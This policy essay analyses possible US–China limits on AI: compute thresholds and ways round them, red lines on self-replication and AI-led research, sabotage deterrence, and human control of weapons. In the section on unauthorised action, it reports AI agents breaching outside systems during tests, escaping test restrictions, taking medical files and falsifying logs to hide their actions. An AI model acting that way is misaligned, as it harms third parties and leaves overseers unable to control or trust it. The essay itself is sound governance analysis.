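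Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who first made the case for compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that training compute works as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. This is a weaker claim than a treaty would require. Including some harmless models in the filter does little harm because the closer look will clear them, but a ban has no second stage to do this. Heim has since co-written a study of how states could verify rules on both training and running AI systems, according to the references in the MIRI draft.

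Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in the same year that the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, that it was already changing, and that compute thresholds as governments were using them would probably fail to reduce risk. She has since co-founded Adaption Labs, a company relying on methods other than ever larger training runs. Her objection applies more to the level of the threshold than to its clarity, since two governments could still tell whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, even though they might no longer have a good reason to care.

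### How quickly the number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Other estimates put the factor at around 6 or even 60.

If the gain is *g* times a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP after ln(100) ÷ ln(*g*) years. The table also shows the change in the number of H100s needed for a three-month run, which is 13,000 today for 10²⁶ FLOP.

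| Efficiency gain each year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of today's 10²⁶ | H100s needed after one year | H100s needed after three years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 4,300 | 480 | 6.1 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 2,200 | 60 | 3.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 220 | Fewer than 1 | 1.6 |

At the lowest rate, the hardware would take several years to become too small to find. At the highest, a cluster that intelligence services could probably detect today would shrink within two years to one that a small company could keep in a cupboard, and the treaty would protect against very little almost as soon as governments had ratified it.

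The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure is an average over many years of progress in language models, but that progress is uneven. The same researchers found that the *transformer*, the design nearly all current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. An estimate from a short period may or may not include such a jump.

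Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on whether researchers measure the compute needed to reach a new ability or to match an existing one. The first developer uses compute on failed attempts because it doesn't know which methods will work. Later developers can copy the methods that did, and can train on text that the first model generated. The compute needed to catch up should therefore fall faster than the compute needed to push ahead, and a treaty meant to keep everyone below a known level of danger has to account for the faster rate. Estimates vary with the choice of test too, since developers may have become much more efficient at training models to program and only slightly more efficient at training them for other work.

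Such a trend may not continue. A method that saves compute in a very large run may save less in a small one, and researchers who could no longer do large runs would find it harder to discover new methods. But the past averages come from a period when chips were getting cheaper and more plentiful. A cap on training would give every laboratory a strong reason to work on efficiency, just as navies built more cruisers when the Washington treaty limited their battleships.

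Scher and colleagues propose banning much AI research along with large training runs. If training efficiency triples each year, they write, any inspection system that was not "draconian" would last only a few years. Their limit on compute therefore depends on a limit on research, which outsiders would find far harder to observe. Countries outside the agreement could also keep publishing better methods. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome its disadvantage this way, which seems right if efficiency triples each year but doubtful if it grows 60-fold.

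### Ways round the count

Training compute is a poorer measure of a model's abilities if the model can also use a lot of compute when answering, as reasoning models do. This *inference compute* doesn't count towards a training limit, so two governments could both keep to 10²⁴ FLOP while one got much better results by running its models for longer or running many more copies. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include inference compute. Including it would be awkward for a treaty, because the total would keep growing as long as anyone used the model.

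*Reinforcement learning* makes it harder to say where training ends. The model attempts many problems, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that succeed. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 300 billion tokens of attempts, and its developer trains it on the successful third. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10²² FLOP, and training on the successful ones takes another 6 × 10²². The developer is within MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training if only the training counts, but over it if the writing counts too. MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training but does not say plainly whether the unsuccessful attempts count.

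A developer could also divide further training into several runs and keep each one just below the limit. The American bill addresses this by counting the original run and any later "substantial modification" toward its 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That leaves room to argue over which modifications are substantial, but it is a better rule than counting each run separately.

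With *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's ability, but its compute count includes only its own training. A country could distill any of the dozens of existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP into new models that complied with the limit, even though much of their ability came from runs that would now break it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would keep a list of permitted methods and could refuse to approve distillation for runs above 10²² FLOP, but they would have no say over smaller runs.

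Finally, a government could spread one training run over many small sites. By MIRI's figures, a single group of 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such groups could do it in about a week if they worked together perfectly, or in ten or eleven weeks if slow connections cut their speed by nine-tenths. The draft forbids this because it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that a hundred rooms of computers in different cities were working on the same run.

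Careful wording could address each of these problems, but every fix adds a rule about what to count, so an outside observer needs to know more about a training run to judge whether it was legal. A simple limit such as "Nobody trains above 10²⁴" would gradually become a technical annex that few politicians could explain.

### Should the number change on a schedule?

Almost everyone who proposes a compute threshold wants governments to revise it. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want their treaty's members to meet at least once a year to review it, and that Heim and Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The American draft would have an official recommend changes to its definitions each year, starting by January 2028.

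Revising a threshold often makes sense when crossing it only triggers paperwork, because a company gains or loses little by coming under the rule or dropping out of it. Between rival states, each revision would reopen the question of how much each side gives up. Governments would also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Regulators who want to watch only the most advanced models have reason to raise it as models grow, while a treaty meant to keep capability constant has to lower it.

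The procedure in the MIRI draft shows how hard it could be to tighten a compute limit. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could restore the looser limit by refusing approval. Such a limit might hold well against a sudden breach and still fail because the two countries could never agree to tighten it.

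An automatic schedule would avoid some of this. The two governments could agree at the start that the limit would fall by a factor of ten every two years, from 10²⁴ to 10²³ and then to 10²², unless both agreed otherwise. This is equivalent to a threefold gain each year, and each new limit would still be a round number. Both sides would know the future limits years ahead, so neither would take a reduction as a sign of who was getting the upper hand. The Montreal Protocol worked partly in this way. It set dates for phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members brought many of those dates forward without the agreement collapsing. But industry had found substitutes for most of the chemicals, which made each step easier, and nothing similar would make it easier to give up AI.

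A schedule has to be based on a guess about how fast methods will improve. If they actually improved sixfold a year, the limit would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months. If they improved 60-fold a year, it would have to do so about every 7 months. The limit also could not keep falling for long. After four years the ban would begin at 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in a week, and inspectors would have to look for clusters that the MIRI draft does not now cover.

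A schedule agreed in advance probably harms shared expectations less than repeated negotiation does, and it might keep a compute limit useful for a few years if progress in efficiency stays near the low estimate. That could be long enough for a temporary pause, but it would not be long enough for the halt of possibly decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. They recognise this, and so want to restrict research as well.

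### Other lines drawn with compute

Some of these difficulties come from choosing a number of operations for each run, and governments could measure compute in other ways.

Rival states could freeze training at the size of the largest run so far. This limit needs no theory about what is dangerous, and the status quo is often a focal point. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which states temporarily promise not to exceed existing capabilities and use compute limits to show that they are keeping the promise. But companies often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so the two sides would first have to agree on how large existing runs were, and each would have reason to exaggerate its own. A separate freeze for each country would lock in the lead of whichever had trained the larger model, while a common freeze at the larger figure would let the other catch up. In laboratory experiments,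 obvious options were much less effective as focal points when they favoured one player, and here the choice of freeze would determine which side was favoured.

A cap on the size of clusters would limit hardware instead of training runs. A data centre remains after a run ends, so inspectors wouldn't have to be there during the run. It is hard to decide where to set the cap. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "covered data center" as one that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s. Other governments could easily see a building of that size, but at the speed assumed earlier it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. A cap low enough to prevent such runs would be far harder to check, and it would also shut down the large data centres that answer customers' questions unless governments exempted them.

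The limit could also be set by training cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival American bill that would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Ministers and voters can understand a sum of money more easily than 10²⁶ operations. But as chips get cheaper, the same sum buys more compute, so the limit would loosen every year when it should tighten. China would also have little reason to accept a measure based on American prices.

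A ban on all large training runs, with existing models free to operate, would come closest to limiting the kind of activity rather than the amount. Inspectors at a big data centre would only need to detect training, not measure it. Scher and colleagues already expect monitoring to begin by distinguishing training from ordinary use. Such a ban would also have no slightly higher ceiling for the two sides to fall back on if one broke it.

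A rule of "no new training in large data centres" would still need a number to define "large", and governments would want exceptions. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, some of them above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training is also harder to distinguish from use than it was a few years ago, because a data centre generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like one answering customers. An inspector might have to trace where the answers went. Even so, the rule would be easier to explain than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and more efficient training methods would not help anyone get around it in large data centres. Outside them, each improvement in efficiency would still let smaller clusters do more.

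## Proposed limits on AI autonomy and AI-led research

A compute limit restricts what goes into an AI system, but many campaigners would rather forbid certain things a system does, either entirely or without a person's permission. These proposals are more like "no nuclear weapons" than "no more than 10²⁴ operations", and people can understand them without knowing how computation is measured.

### The calls for red lines

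The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the best-known early list of red lines for AI. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post by supporters. A 2026 report from the campaign described six areas of convergence. In September 2026, a group of national leaders called for control of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

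Many people want limits, but they may not share a focal point. In Schelling's test, people have to write down the same limit, and someone could sign the Global Call without having any particular one in mind. The organisers left their examples to a separate list of questions and answers. The examples ranged from AI systems with authority to launch nuclear weapons to chatbots that pretend to be human.

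In an online dispute about the campaign, a critic complained that almost none of these examples had a clear trigger. Models kept getting better at tests related to self-replication, he wrote, but he saw no Schelling threshold, meaning a level of performance that stood out from the others. Some of the lines seemed to have been crossed already, since governments were using AI for mass surveillance. He then made up three red lines of his own, against AI that takes people's jobs, says inaccurate things or uses scarce water. He thought all three were terrible red lines but couldn't see how they differed in form from the campaign's.

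A campaign organiser admitted that limits on AI behaviour leave some cases unclear, but he argued that governments should create a threshold if no natural one exists. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants accept some yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, and they could have chosen one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 without much harm. He said the call for limits was only a first step, and a technical body could work out the definitions later and update them.

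The organiser is right that an arbitrary line can work, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did. However, the critic's complaint is more serious for a treaty between rivals than for domestic law. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, so it doesn't much matter whether the airline finds the number natural. The United States and China would have no regulator above them, and each would want the technical body to choose definitions that suited it.

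### Uses, behaviours and abilities

Supporters of the call distinguish red lines for uses from red lines for behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance restricts what people may do, even if the system is capable of it, while a behavioural line restricts the system, for example by requiring it to refuse to help anyone with a biological weapon. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems would stay within the behavioural lines. In a blog post, the supporters say developers probably couldn't do this for many current systems.

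So far, governments outside the United States and China have mostly prohibited uses of AI rather than capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there covered uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that regulators can't enforce a prohibition on uses until harm has occurred, which is a drawback of this approach.

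This pattern might mean that governments find it easier to agree on limits to use, and it fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to limit use instead of possession. But these governments are regulating models built abroad by companies they can't license, so they may restrict uses because they have little power to regulate anything else. The United States and China could go further because the developers are on their own territory.

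### No self-replication

Supporters of the Global Call expect self-replication to be easier to define than most behaviours because copying involves identifiable actions. They admit that it is hard to say whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power counts as power-seeking.

Chinese officials have warned of the same danger. NDTV's *Explained* describes a safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw in September 2024, which said that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes the regulator repeating the warning in 2025.

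| Text | What it says about self-replication | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue, 2024 | "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval" | An act |
| Global Call's list of examples, 2025 | Nobody should develop or deploy systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation | An ability |
| Chinese frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Future AI may replicate itself | Nothing; they describe a danger |

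*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the Beijing wording. A developer can log what an AI system does but has to test for what it is able to do, which brings back the arguments about harnesses and numbers of attempts.

A limit on AI systems copying themselves without human approval depends on what counts as approval. Companies routinely copy their models to serve more customers, and AI agents start more copies of the same model to divide up a task. People accept this copying because a person set it up. But if an engineer tells an agent to rent as many servers as it needs, it is unclear whether she has approved every copy it then starts.

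Negotiators could draw a narrower and perhaps brighter line by forbidding any AI system to move its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, onto a machine outside its developer's control. This rule would still allow ordinary copying, and a system could not partly break it. But it makes little sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that Chinese developers increasingly promote such models.

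The Beijing wording would also permit a government to release a military AI program designed to spread through an enemy's networks, because the program would be copying itself with explicit human approval.

A rival government would rarely see a breach. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The developer might notice the traffic, but a foreign intelligence service probably wouldn't unless a copy turned up in its own country.

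This may not matter much, because neither government has an obvious reason to want a system that copies itself beyond its control. With so little to gain from cheating, both might keep the limit even if detection were poor. But then the limit would resemble the bans on weapons that states could do without, and it would do little to slow the competition between the two governments.

### No AI-built successors without human involvement

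The Beijing sentence also forbids an AI system from improving itself. This concern usually arises about AI research, where the proposed line is that no AI should build its successor without human involvement. People designing the next model is different in kind from machines doing it alone, but the line is hard to apply because laboratories are moving gradually from one to the other.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, so Anthropic had not crossed the line, and it would not have crossed it at 95 per cent either if people were still supervising. Human involvement can shrink from a researcher who checks every result, to one who checks a tenth of them, to a manager who approves a monthly summary, without reaching zero.

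A treaty could instead cap the share of research that AI leads, but that would be a numerical limit, and the number would depend on how the share is measured. For example, AI might lead 26 per cent of a laboratory's projects, but those projects might be small and use only 5 per cent of its research computing. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so a rival government would hardly accept them as evidence.

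OpenAI's safety rules also measure speed. By one of their definitions, AI research is fully automated when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and this pace continues for several months. This definition can be applied without knowing who did the work. But a rival would have to wait several months to be sure that a company had crossed the line, and by then the company might be far ahead.

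Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about such limits in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make companies' work more transparent.

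One forecaster objected that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger people worry about. A benchmark score, for example, is clear but is not itself what people fear. A researcher at a leading company thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Others worried that a line drawn too early might block useful work and that one drawn too late would achieve nothing. One participant expected developers to pass any near-term threshold and find that it was "not that big of a deal".

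A former company researcher made perhaps the best case for red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Rivals who don't trust each other's judgement may well want such a supervisor. The other participants were mostly thinking about regulation, where a government can adjust the rules as it learns more.

The sample is small and not random, since ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author coded the interviews alone, using Claude to sort the answers for some of the charts. The interviews are more than a year old. A professor from China said at the time that people there thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, was years away, if it was possible at all.

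Chinese opinion seems to have moved since. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Some readers took this as the journal's own view, and the article didn't call for a slowdown. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". OpenAI also plans to build automated researchers. The idea is becoming more familiar in both countries, but companies in both want to do what the line would forbid.

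A limit would probably also look unequal. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, *China Daily* described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. Engineers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still months or more behind. If they hope to catch up through AI-led research, they would see a ban on it as locking in their disadvantage, even if that was not its purpose.

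And hardly anyone outside the company would see a breach. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear prediction, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Such a model might speed up a company's work for months before a foreign government knew it existed.

### No unauthorised action on outside systems

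In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR's investigation suggests that they were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

Anthropic disclosed similar cases that same month, in which its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Schwab and colleagues cite a count by the UK's AI Security Institute of 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. NDTV reports the same kind of problem in a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it says got round the restrictions of a British test environment.

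In June an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data bypassed a security block. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the agent entered the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September.

These cases suggest a line against AI agents entering other people's computer systems without permission. This is a limit of kind rather than degree, and it resembles the laws against computer intrusion that most countries already have. It also seems salient to people who think about relations between the US and Chinese governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the planned US–China incident channel, although the governments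 would still have to agree how serious an incident must be.

Some cases are borderline, such as an agent that collects public web pages against the owner's wishes. A harm threshold would exclude the trivial ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a threshold that high would also have excluded every incident described here.

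A bigger difficulty is that "unauthorised" can mean without the network owner's permission or without the agent operator's. The agents that entered Hugging Face had no permission from its owners, and OpenAI hadn't told them to do it either. If a spy agency sends an AI agent into a foreign ministry's network, the agent has its operator's permission but not the network owner's. Governments that spy on each other's networks are unlikely to stop. They might agree to a narrower rule against agents that act without their own operator's authority, but the victim of an intrusion usually can't tell whether the operator authorised it.

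Intrusions are easier to observe than self-replication or AI-led research because they leave evidence on somebody else's machine. But detection still depends heavily on the victim noticing that evidence. In the Australian case, the intruder's own developer discovered the breach, and the Australian government learned of it about three months after it happened.

No government ordered any of these intrusions, and the companies didn't intend them. This is a problem for a self-enforcing limit because the threat of retaliation can deter deliberate cheating but not mistakes. Even if the threat makes developers more careful, their systems may still be unreliable.

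Accidents also weaken the deterrent against deliberate breaches. In the two-state example at the start, the limit held if a secret breach had a one-in-four chance of discovery each year. If there is also a one-in-four chance each year that an accident ends the agreement and starts a permanent race, keeping the limit is worth 10 instead of 15, because the agreement may end early. The yearly chance of discovery then has to rise to about two in three to deter deliberate cheating.

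The obvious remedy is to forgive accidents. Two governments could promise to stop a runaway agent, report it quickly and pay for the damage, and to retaliate only against repeated or concealed intrusions. OpenAI's three months would then be a clearer breach than the intrusion itself. But a government that hacks on purpose could blame an escaped agent and apologise. That excuse would become less believable after several incidents, especially if the agents repeatedly reached military secrets.

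### Fixed lines or shifting responses

Chinese experts disagree about whether red lines are useful. Li Yan heads technology and cybersecurity research at CICIR, a state research institute. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she favours an international framework that would cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines. Liu Chong, of the same institute, would rather have levels of response that shift with circumstances than one fixed red line.

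Liu's approach suits a technology whose tests go out of date within months, and it would let governments respond to a small accident in a small way. But neither side would know exactly what the other will tolerate, and in the threshold experiments, restraint mostly broke down under that kind of uncertainty. A compromise might fix which acts count and vary the response with the damage, but the two governments would still have to agree on the acts.

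China's top leaders still speak about controlling AI in very general terms. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". An American president could easily say the same. An inspector could not use either phrase to determine whether a laboratory in which AI leads a quarter of the research is still under human control.

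### Sabotage as enforcement

Some strategists think that rivals will restrain each other without agreeing on a line. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, first through espionage and covert cyberattacks and in the worst case by bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the bid.

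This would be self-enforcing in the sense used here, since the parties themselves judge and punish breaches. It also addresses a weakness of the two-state example, because sabotage could end a short lead before it became decisive.

Critics object that nobody has defined what would trigger the sabotage. "A bid for dominance" describes a purpose, and a large data centre or a rising share of AI-led research could serve that purpose or an ordinary commercial one. A state can't avoid crossing a line if it doesn't know where the line is. Its rival may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a commercial project if it acts on suspicion.

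Defenders can reply that nuclear threats have often been vague about what would trigger them, and that some uncertainty makes a rival cautious. That is true, but everyone would recognise the use of a nuclear weapon, while no comparable event marks a laboratory's move from 26 to 40 per cent AI-led research. For sabotage to deter anything short of open war, both governments will need roughly the same idea of what provokes it, so they still have to choose a line.

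Sabotage would also conflict with the limit on outside systems, because its milder forms involve breaking into a rival's computers, perhaps with AI agents. A government that relied on the threat of sabotage would have to keep the right to do what the limit forbids. A rival that found an agent in its data centre would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident, a spy or the start of an attack.

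## Agreements on human control of weapons

American and Chinese leaders have adopted none of these limits on how AI develops or behaves, but they have twice reached some understanding that people should keep control of certain military decisions. The wording that governments agree to or strike from drafts is better evidence of which limits they would accept than any campaigner's list.

### Two understandings between leaders

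On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither defined human control or said how anyone would check it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the main news was China's agreement.

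Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

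These are three different limits. A drone that picked out and killed one soldier on its own would break the first but probably not the second, which covers only major actions. Under the third, a general could launch a large operation and let machines choose every target.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi had already used that phrase at the September summit in Washington, so it reveals little about what he accepted in Shenzhen.

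American diplomats at arms talks in Geneva that week gave Bessent some support, saying the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian. But this is also an American account, and it describes a discussion rather than an agreement to a limit. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

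Rivals can keep an unwritten limit if each can see what the other is doing, as both sides could when they kept the fighting inside Korea. In this case, neither the wording nor the conduct is visible. Trump and Xi may understand each other, but a Chinese officer who wanted to comply would not know which of Bessent's versions the Americans expected him to follow.

### A channel for incidents

At their September summit, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and both governments published accounts of the agreement. The accounts are similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, except that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI.

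*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither side has said what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, adds that each government must first require its own companies to report incidents, because it can't warn the other about accidents it doesn't know about.

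The missing definition matters mainly if each side must use the channel to report certain events, because failing to report one is a breach only when both sides agree that it was such an event. A channel that either side may use whenever it is worried, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, hardly needs a definition.

Even a voluntary communication channel could help with accidents, because a government could explain within hours that a runaway agent's actions were not an attack. Its rival would still have to answer and believe it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

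### How much a machine may do alone

Weapons can be autonomous to different degrees. Most governments say they oppose weapons that decide on their own whom to kill, but they cannot agree which weapons those are, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

| Degree | What the machine does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Flags possible targets | Investigates and chooses | Software that searches drone video for vehicles |
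| Approval | Chooses a target | Must approve it before the weapon fires | An officer working through a machine-made list |
| Supervision | Chooses and fires | Watches and can stop it | Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles |
| No supervision | Chooses and fires | Cannot intervene after launch | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars |

Militaries have used weapons of the last two kinds for decades, sometimes because people are too slow to respond. A ship that first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 700 metres a second, has about 36 seconds before it arrives. Crews can move some weapons from one row of the table to another by changing a setting, and an observer who saw only the weapon or the wreckage could not tell which setting they had used.

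The American rules do not forbid any of these degrees. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires commanders and operators to exercise an appropriate level of human judgement, as Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises it. That level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Xinhua, citing The Washington Post, reported that Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, due within 90 days, and that the government had not published one by late September.

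China favours a narrow prohibition. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In papers for the UN talks, it described the weapons it considers unacceptable as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to teach themselves new behaviour. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be banned, so an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable, and few armies would want a weapon without one.

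The American standard is vague and the Chinese ban is fairly clear, but neither would require its author to give up much.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026 a group of experts finished draft rules for AI weapons. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day. These included requirements that a person review targets selected by AI and that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Fakti.bg reports that the two delegations worked in closed session for about 15 hours, each with some ten lawyers.

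The members then met in November for a review conference, held every five years or so, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But diplomats who spoke to The Guardian thought that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans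 had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had voted for negotiations the month before.

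The states that resisted a binding treaty were mostly those that build autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel, and The Guardian adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which preferred a non-binding agreement. China was open to a new protocol. This was an easy position to take because China defined autonomous weapons narrowly, and perhaps also because Russia was likely to block a treaty anyway.

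In February, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain had signed a weaker commitment, a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China stayed out of that one too, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported, in which states support restraint in theory but fear that their adversaries won't practise it. The two-state example has the same problem when there is no credible punishment for cheating.

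These talks make the Shenzhen understanding look less demanding. Two months before Bessent announced that humans must be involved, his government's diplomats had removed a sentence specifying what a human involved would have to do.

### No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons

The line that Biden and Xi endorsed has most of the features Schelling wanted in a focal point. It contains no number, anyone can understand it, and it builds on a firebreak that governments have kept since 1945. If people took Schelling's matching test for limits on military AI, many would probably write down this one.

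Governments also give up very little by keeping this agreement. Leaders seldom want to share the power to launch nuclear weapons, even with their own generals, and a government whose software started a nuclear war by mistake would be destroyed along with its enemy. Unlike in the two-state example, a breach would normally leave a government worse off even if nobody found out.

The main exception is a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the link to the leadership failed, Perimeter could pass on the launch order with much less human involvement than usual. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave China's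 leaders only minutes to decide and could tempt them to reduce human involvement too.

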